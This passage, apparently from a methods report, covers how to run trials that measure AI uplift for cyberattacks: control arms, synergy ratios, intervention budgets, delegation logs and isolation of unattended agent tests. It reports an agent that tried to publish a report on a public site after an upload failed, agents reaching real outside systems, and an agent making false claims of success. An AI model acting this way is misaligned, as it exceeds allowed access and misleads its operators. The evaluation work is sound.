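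Researchers can keep the AI model's version fixed for weeks if the developer cooperates. Monitoring is less reliable because it covers the study's computers but not a participant's phone at home. Separate schedules cannot stop participants from contacting one another online, and early waves have more time to pass on what they learned. Recording participants' skill lets researchers describe learning but not remove it, and some learning is part of what AI gives a real attacker. Two or three supervised days are probably the best compromise for a first trial, since people would have time to build and reuse a tool, but this is too short to show what months of practice would add.

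### Results that are out of date on publication

Four weeks after RAND published its cyberattack trial, Sperisen and colleagues published the retest in which newer AI agents quickly solved the same challenges. Critics can reasonably object to spending months on a trial whose results will describe obsolete models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that AI develops too fast for traditional experiments to keep up.

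Researchers can keep the targets and the unassisted results and rerun only the arms with AI. With 50 people per arm, each update of a two-arm trial would need 50 new participants instead of 100. RAND's retest is a partial precedent: it reused the challenges but had no new participants.

The drawback of this saving is that participants are no longer randomly assigned to the arms. The new participants may be more skilled than the old ones, or have better scanners and published attack code that did not exist before. Unaided performance may also decline as people come to rely on AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI on 12 problems solved fewer of the next three without it than a control group did, and skipped more. Some of that gap may not be due to reliance, since the screening did not remove people who couldn't do the problems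 but had submitted the AI's answers. A short experiment also can't show what years of reliance would do to skilled attackers.

To test whether the old arm is still a fair comparison, researchers could randomly assign a few of the new participants to work without AI. With the spread of times in the earlier example, comparing 15 new people with 50 old ones would measure any shift to within about 0.8 hours. That would reveal a large shift but not a half-hour one, which would matter when the whole effect of AI is one hour. Even with unlimited new participants, the uncertainty would be about 0.4 hours, because the old arm has only 50 people. Researchers who intend to reuse an unassisted arm should make it large from the start.

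The old results would still be useful even if there were a clear difference. A comparison with new unaided people measures what AI adds for people today, while the old arm provides a fixed reference point for measuring how much attackers have improved. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that constantly updating the reference point creates a "boiling frog" problem, in which small steps hide a large total change.

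When targets are reused, their solutions could leak online and end up in a model's training data. To check for this, researchers can hold back some targets of similar difficulty from the first trial and mix them in later. If agents finish the old targets much faster than the new ones, they may be recalling solutions, and the apparent speedup would be poor evidence of how fast they could attack an unfamiliar network.

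## How to measure delegation to agents

Delegation means handing steps or decisions of an operation to an agent. Counting operations or timing a campaign measures what an operator and an AI system achieve together, but not how much the operator contributed. An agent that needs little help from its operator can work on many targets at once, and people with little skill can use it, so a trial should measure how much help the agent needs.

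### Three conditions instead of two

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions for an uplift study. People work without AI but with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system does the same tasks by itself, and people work with the AI through the interface they would have in real life. Comparing people with and without AI gives the uplift ratio, U. The AI-alone condition makes it possible to calculate a second number, the synergy ratio:

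S = (performance of human with AI) / max(human alone, AI alone)

If S is above 1, the person and the AI did better together than either could alone. If S is 1, one of them could have done as well alone, and if it is below 1, working together made the result worse. The success rates in this table are invented.

| Invented case | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
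| Skilled partnership | 10% | 20% | 60% | 6 | 3 |
| Human relays the AI's work | 10% | 60% | 60% | 6 | 1 |
| Human gets in the way | 10% | 80% | 60% | 6 | 0.75 |

A trial with only two arms would show a sixfold uplift in all three cases, although they pose different risks. In a skilled partnership, the number of skilled people limits the number of attacks. If the agent would have succeeded without the person's help, anyone who can start an agent has the same ability and can start as many as they can pay for.

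Scores from the computer-based biology trial imply that S was about 0.5 on the test of molecular biology techniques, where novices with LLMs did worse than the best model alone, and about 1.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, where they did better. Both figures assume that unaided novices did worse than the model. They are also somewhat unfair to participants, who couldn't know in advance which model was best.

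The synergy ratio also tends to be too low in small samples, because its denominator is the larger of two estimates, which tends to be too high by chance. Suppose people alone, AI alone and the two together all have a true success rate of 40%. With 20 attempts each, the better of the two solo conditions would score about 46% on average, and S would be roughly 0.87 instead of 1.

S also ignores the operator's time, which is a bigger problem for measuring throughput. If an agent succeeds against 60% of targets alone and 63% with supervision, S is 1.05, even if the supervision takes an hour per target that the operator could have spent starting more agents. To find out whether it is worth the time, researchers have to vary how much supervision they allow.

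### Randomised intervention budgets

Researchers could randomly assign operators to one of three limits once an agent has started: no interventions, a fixed number per operation, or as many as they like. An intervention would be any message, command or approval that reaches the agent after it starts, including answers to its questions. If the agent asks for help when the operator has no interventions left, the software would tell it to use its own judgement.

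Under every rule, the operator would still write the initial instructions and check the result. In a separate AI-alone arm, the agent would get standard instructions from the researchers. Comparing that arm with the no-intervention arm would show how much a good initial briefing adds.

No known misuse trial has randomised intervention in this way. In the closest published work, *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) limited how many questions agents could ask during customer-service tasks. Agents limited to one, two or three questions achieved 86–94% of the task score they achieved with unlimited questions. But agents that asked nothing already achieved roughly 70% of that score, so the three limits preserved only 49%, 71% and 80% of the gain from asking. A misuse trial therefore needs the no-intervention arm to measure how much a limited number of interventions adds.

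The same experiment suggests that software should enforce the limit. Telling agents to ask questions sparingly reduced the demands on users' attention by only 16%, while a hard limit of one question reduced them by 73%. People might follow such an instruction better than agents do, but an operator who could earn a bonus has a reason to interpret it loosely. Another model simulated the users, so the experiment can't show how people would use a limited budget.

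More human help can also make agents fail tasks they would otherwise complete. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks with agents working alone, in equal partnership with a simulated human, and with a simulated human who volunteered information. On research tasks, GPT-4.1's success rate was 13% alone, 67% in partnership and 70% with the more active human. Across the research and coding tasks, 27 tasks that had failed in partnership succeeded with the more active human, but 13 that had succeeded in partnership failed.

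Some of those changes may be due to chance, because each task ran only once under each condition. An agent that succeeds half the time would "rescue" half its failures if researchers ran it again. A trial should therefore compare the rescue rate with the success rate of a second unattended attempt.

Testing one intermediate budget may not show where an agent starts to fail. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) tested an agent that asks for help after a set number of failures in a crafting game. On the harder of two tasks, raising that number from one to three cut the human share of the work from nearly 30% to 10%, but success fell sharply above three. On the easier task, the agent still succeeded every time at five. Researchers should pilot several budgets and place the main trial's budgets around any sharp drop in success.

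Researchers could measure success per operation by assigning a new budget for each target, so that they can compare each operator with themselves. To measure throughput, they would have to keep one budget for the whole shift, because an operator can use time saved on one target to supervise another.

### Success and throughput against human minutes

The results would form two curves, one showing the success rate and the other successes per operator-hour, both plotted against average human minutes per operation. Each point should be the average for an arm, because operators within an arm will probably spend the most time on targets where the agent is struggling. A plot of individual operations could therefore make supervision look harmful even when it helps.

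Human minutes have to include more than the time spent on interventions. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers oversee coding agents from configuration and planning through verification. In the invented example below, the operator spends six minutes per target setting up the run and checking the result, and the rest of the human time is supervision.

| Rule | Human minutes per operation | Success rate | Operations per operator-hour | Successes per operator-hour |
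|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 6 | 30% | 10 | 3.0 |
| Up to three interventions | 10 | 60% | 6 | 3.6 |
| Unlimited | 30 | 80% | 2 | 1.6 |

Unlimited supervision gives the highest success rate, but the limited supervision budget gives more than twice as many successes per operator-hour. An attacker who needs to get into one particular network would therefore supervise more closely than one who wants many victims.

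Small differences in the time routine work takes can change which rule is best. If setup and checking took two minutes instead of six, the three rules would give 9, 6 and about 1.8 successes per operator-hour, and leaving the agents alone would be best.

The table also assumes that the operator always has another agent to attend to. If each agent runs alone for two hours and waits while the operator works on its target, an operator with the limited budget needs 13 agents to stay busy. With only four agents, the three rules would give about 0.6, 1.1 and 1.3 successes per hour of the shift. Unlimited supervision would then be best, because the operator has time to spare. Researchers should report how many agents each operator could run, and ideally test more than one limit.

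### What to log

Five measures would describe how much work operators delegated and how carefully they supervised it.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per operation | Each intervention, its time and what it changed | One message can redirect a whole operation |
| Share of steps without human action | Steps that no person ordered or approved individually, divided by all steps | An agent that keeps retrying raises the share |
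| Longest unattended run | The longest period in which nobody watched or steered the agent | An operator who types nothing may still be watching |
| Approvals without review | Faulty requests that researchers planted and the operator approved, divided by all planted requests | Very obvious faults make review look better than it is |
| Time spent on false reports | Minutes between a false claim of success and the operator's rejection of it | An operator who believes every claim spends no time |

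A log of interventions should describe their content, because a simple count would give a list of suggested directions the same weight as a repair to a broken tool. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) includes a complete log, which records when each intervention happened, its type and what changed. All the interventions were strategic, such as moving to a new phase of the project, and the agent made all the tactical decisions. But one intervention included five example directions, and the paper acknowledges that the agent's later hypotheses included adaptations of all five.

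Success after an intervention also doesn't prove that the agent needed help. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and Chen, 2026) points out that agents sometimes recover from errors by themselves. Randomly assigning budgets deals with this, because the no-intervention arm shows how often agents recover unaided.

Companies already collect some of these measures from everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A trial's longest run is therefore a poor measure of typical delegation, and it tends to be longer when the trial has more runs. Anthropic also warns that better models can finish the same work sooner, which shortens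 turns without reducing autonomy.

Experienced users approved every action automatically in over 40% of sessions, up from about 20% among new users. They also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems, so automatic approval alone is weak evidence that a session is unsupervised. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The data can't show that the drop in interventions caused the higher success rate.

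A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), separated decisions about what to do from decisions about how to do it in about 400,000 sessions. It estimates that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. Each prompt led to about ten agent actions on average. The share of steps without human action can therefore be very high while a person still directs the work, so a misuse trial should record planning decisions separately.

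Manual approval can involve very little review. In a test for Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used these results to justify a new default setting in its own product. Real users may also be more careful, because the testers were not working on projects they cared about. The method is still useful, because approval logs alone don't show whether someone considered a request before approving it.

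Researchers can also use planted faults to compare operators. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants each supervised an agent on two tasks with a hidden defect, two with a blatant defect and two with none. Participants who rated their Python skills more highly oversaw the agent more effectively, but experience with agents had no detectable benefit. A cybersecurity trial should therefore measure participants' security skills separately from their experience with AI.

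### Whether human participants are still necessary

Critics can argue that capable agents make human participants unnecessary. RAND's agents solved challenges that most of its human participants had failed to solve, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed the Zero Energy range in all 12 runs. Once an agent succeeds nearly every time, a human can't raise its success rate much, and testing agents alone is faster and cheaper than recruiting people.

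An operator can always leave an agent to work alone, so the agent's success rate without help is roughly the lowest a sensible operator can achieve with it. If that rate is already high enough to worry a developer, the developer doesn't need a human trial to establish the danger. But if the agent fails, testing it alone can't show whether ten minutes of human help would have been enough for it to succeed.

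Agent-only tests also leave out work that attackers still do. In these tests, researchers choose the target and confirm whether the attack succeeded, while GTG-1002's operators had to choose their own targets and check Claude's claims, some of which were false. A person also directed the final extraction of data, according to Guru and colleagues. The operators may have wanted control over this important step even if the agent could have done it alone, but directing it still took human time, which limits how many targets a person can handle.

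People may also help agents recover from setbacks. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, those that hit an error or another setback ended in verified success 15% of the time when the user seemed to be an expert at the task and 4% when the user seemed to be a novice. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The comparison adjusts for the kind and value of the work, among other things. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a user whose session is going well may look more expert. A trial that randomly assigned supervision would provide stronger evidence.

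Poor human supervision can also reduce an agent's performance, as it may have done in the computer-based biology trial, and an agent-only test would not detect this. NeuroGrid is much weaker evidence of this effect, because its AI-assisted teams had faster median times, although they were slightly slower on average according to one account.

The human arm would stop adding information about success once the trial can rule out any important difference in success between unlimited supervision and none. A non-significant difference is not enough to rule this out. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers set a margin in advance and test whether the true difference falls inside it. If both arms succeed 90% of the time, a trial needs about 150 operations per arm to have an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than 10 percentage points. It needs more if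 operations by the same person tend to have similar outcomes.

The human arm remains useful for longer when measuring throughput than when measuring success. Even if supervision no longer affects success, researchers need to know how long people spend choosing targets, starting runs and checking results. This time stops mattering only when it is so short that the number of agents, rather than the operator's attention, limits output. Researchers would also have to recheck how much help the agent needs when they move to harder or better-defended targets, because an agent that needs none on a passive network may need a lot once defenders start blocking it.

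Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from a model's benchmark scores between human trials, and running new trials only as spot checks or when a model's predicted uplift crosses a threshold. This could save a lot of money, but the nine public evaluations in their review, several without usable results, are too few for a reliable prediction. For now, a reasonable compromise is to test every new agent on its own and add a small human arm when the agent fails or the likely operators change.

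### Isolation of unattended tests

In 2026, agents under evaluation reached real outside systems because the tests were misconfigured. The risk is greater in an unattended arm because the person most likely to notice is absent. Even careful evaluators make configuration errors, as AISI did on Zero Energy.

Researchers should verify that the test network is isolated before any agent starts, rather than infer it from the design. Someone who did not build the network should confirm that nothing inside it can reach an outside system, and repeat the check after every change. The network should contain no working credentials for real services. Instructions to stay within the test are not enough, because an agent that meets an obstacle may look for another way to finish. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff where an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish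 the report on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked the attempt, but the same kind of check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the company's test with 1,053 people, so it should not be the only barrier.

Every unattended run also needs a stop mechanism that works without the agent's cooperation and that the agent cannot change. Researchers should test this mechanism before the trial. Some stops can be automatic, for example when a run exceeds its time or spending limit or tries to contact an address outside the test. Claude Code has a simple rule of this kind that returns the agent to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

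A safety monitor should also watch the runs, as a researcher did throughout the ARTEMIS test. The no-intervention arm can still be valid if the monitor is not a participant and can only stop a run, not advise the agent or the operator. Researchers should count stopped runs as unfinished and report the number in each arm. They should halt the whole trial after any contact with a real outside system until they have found and fixed the cause.
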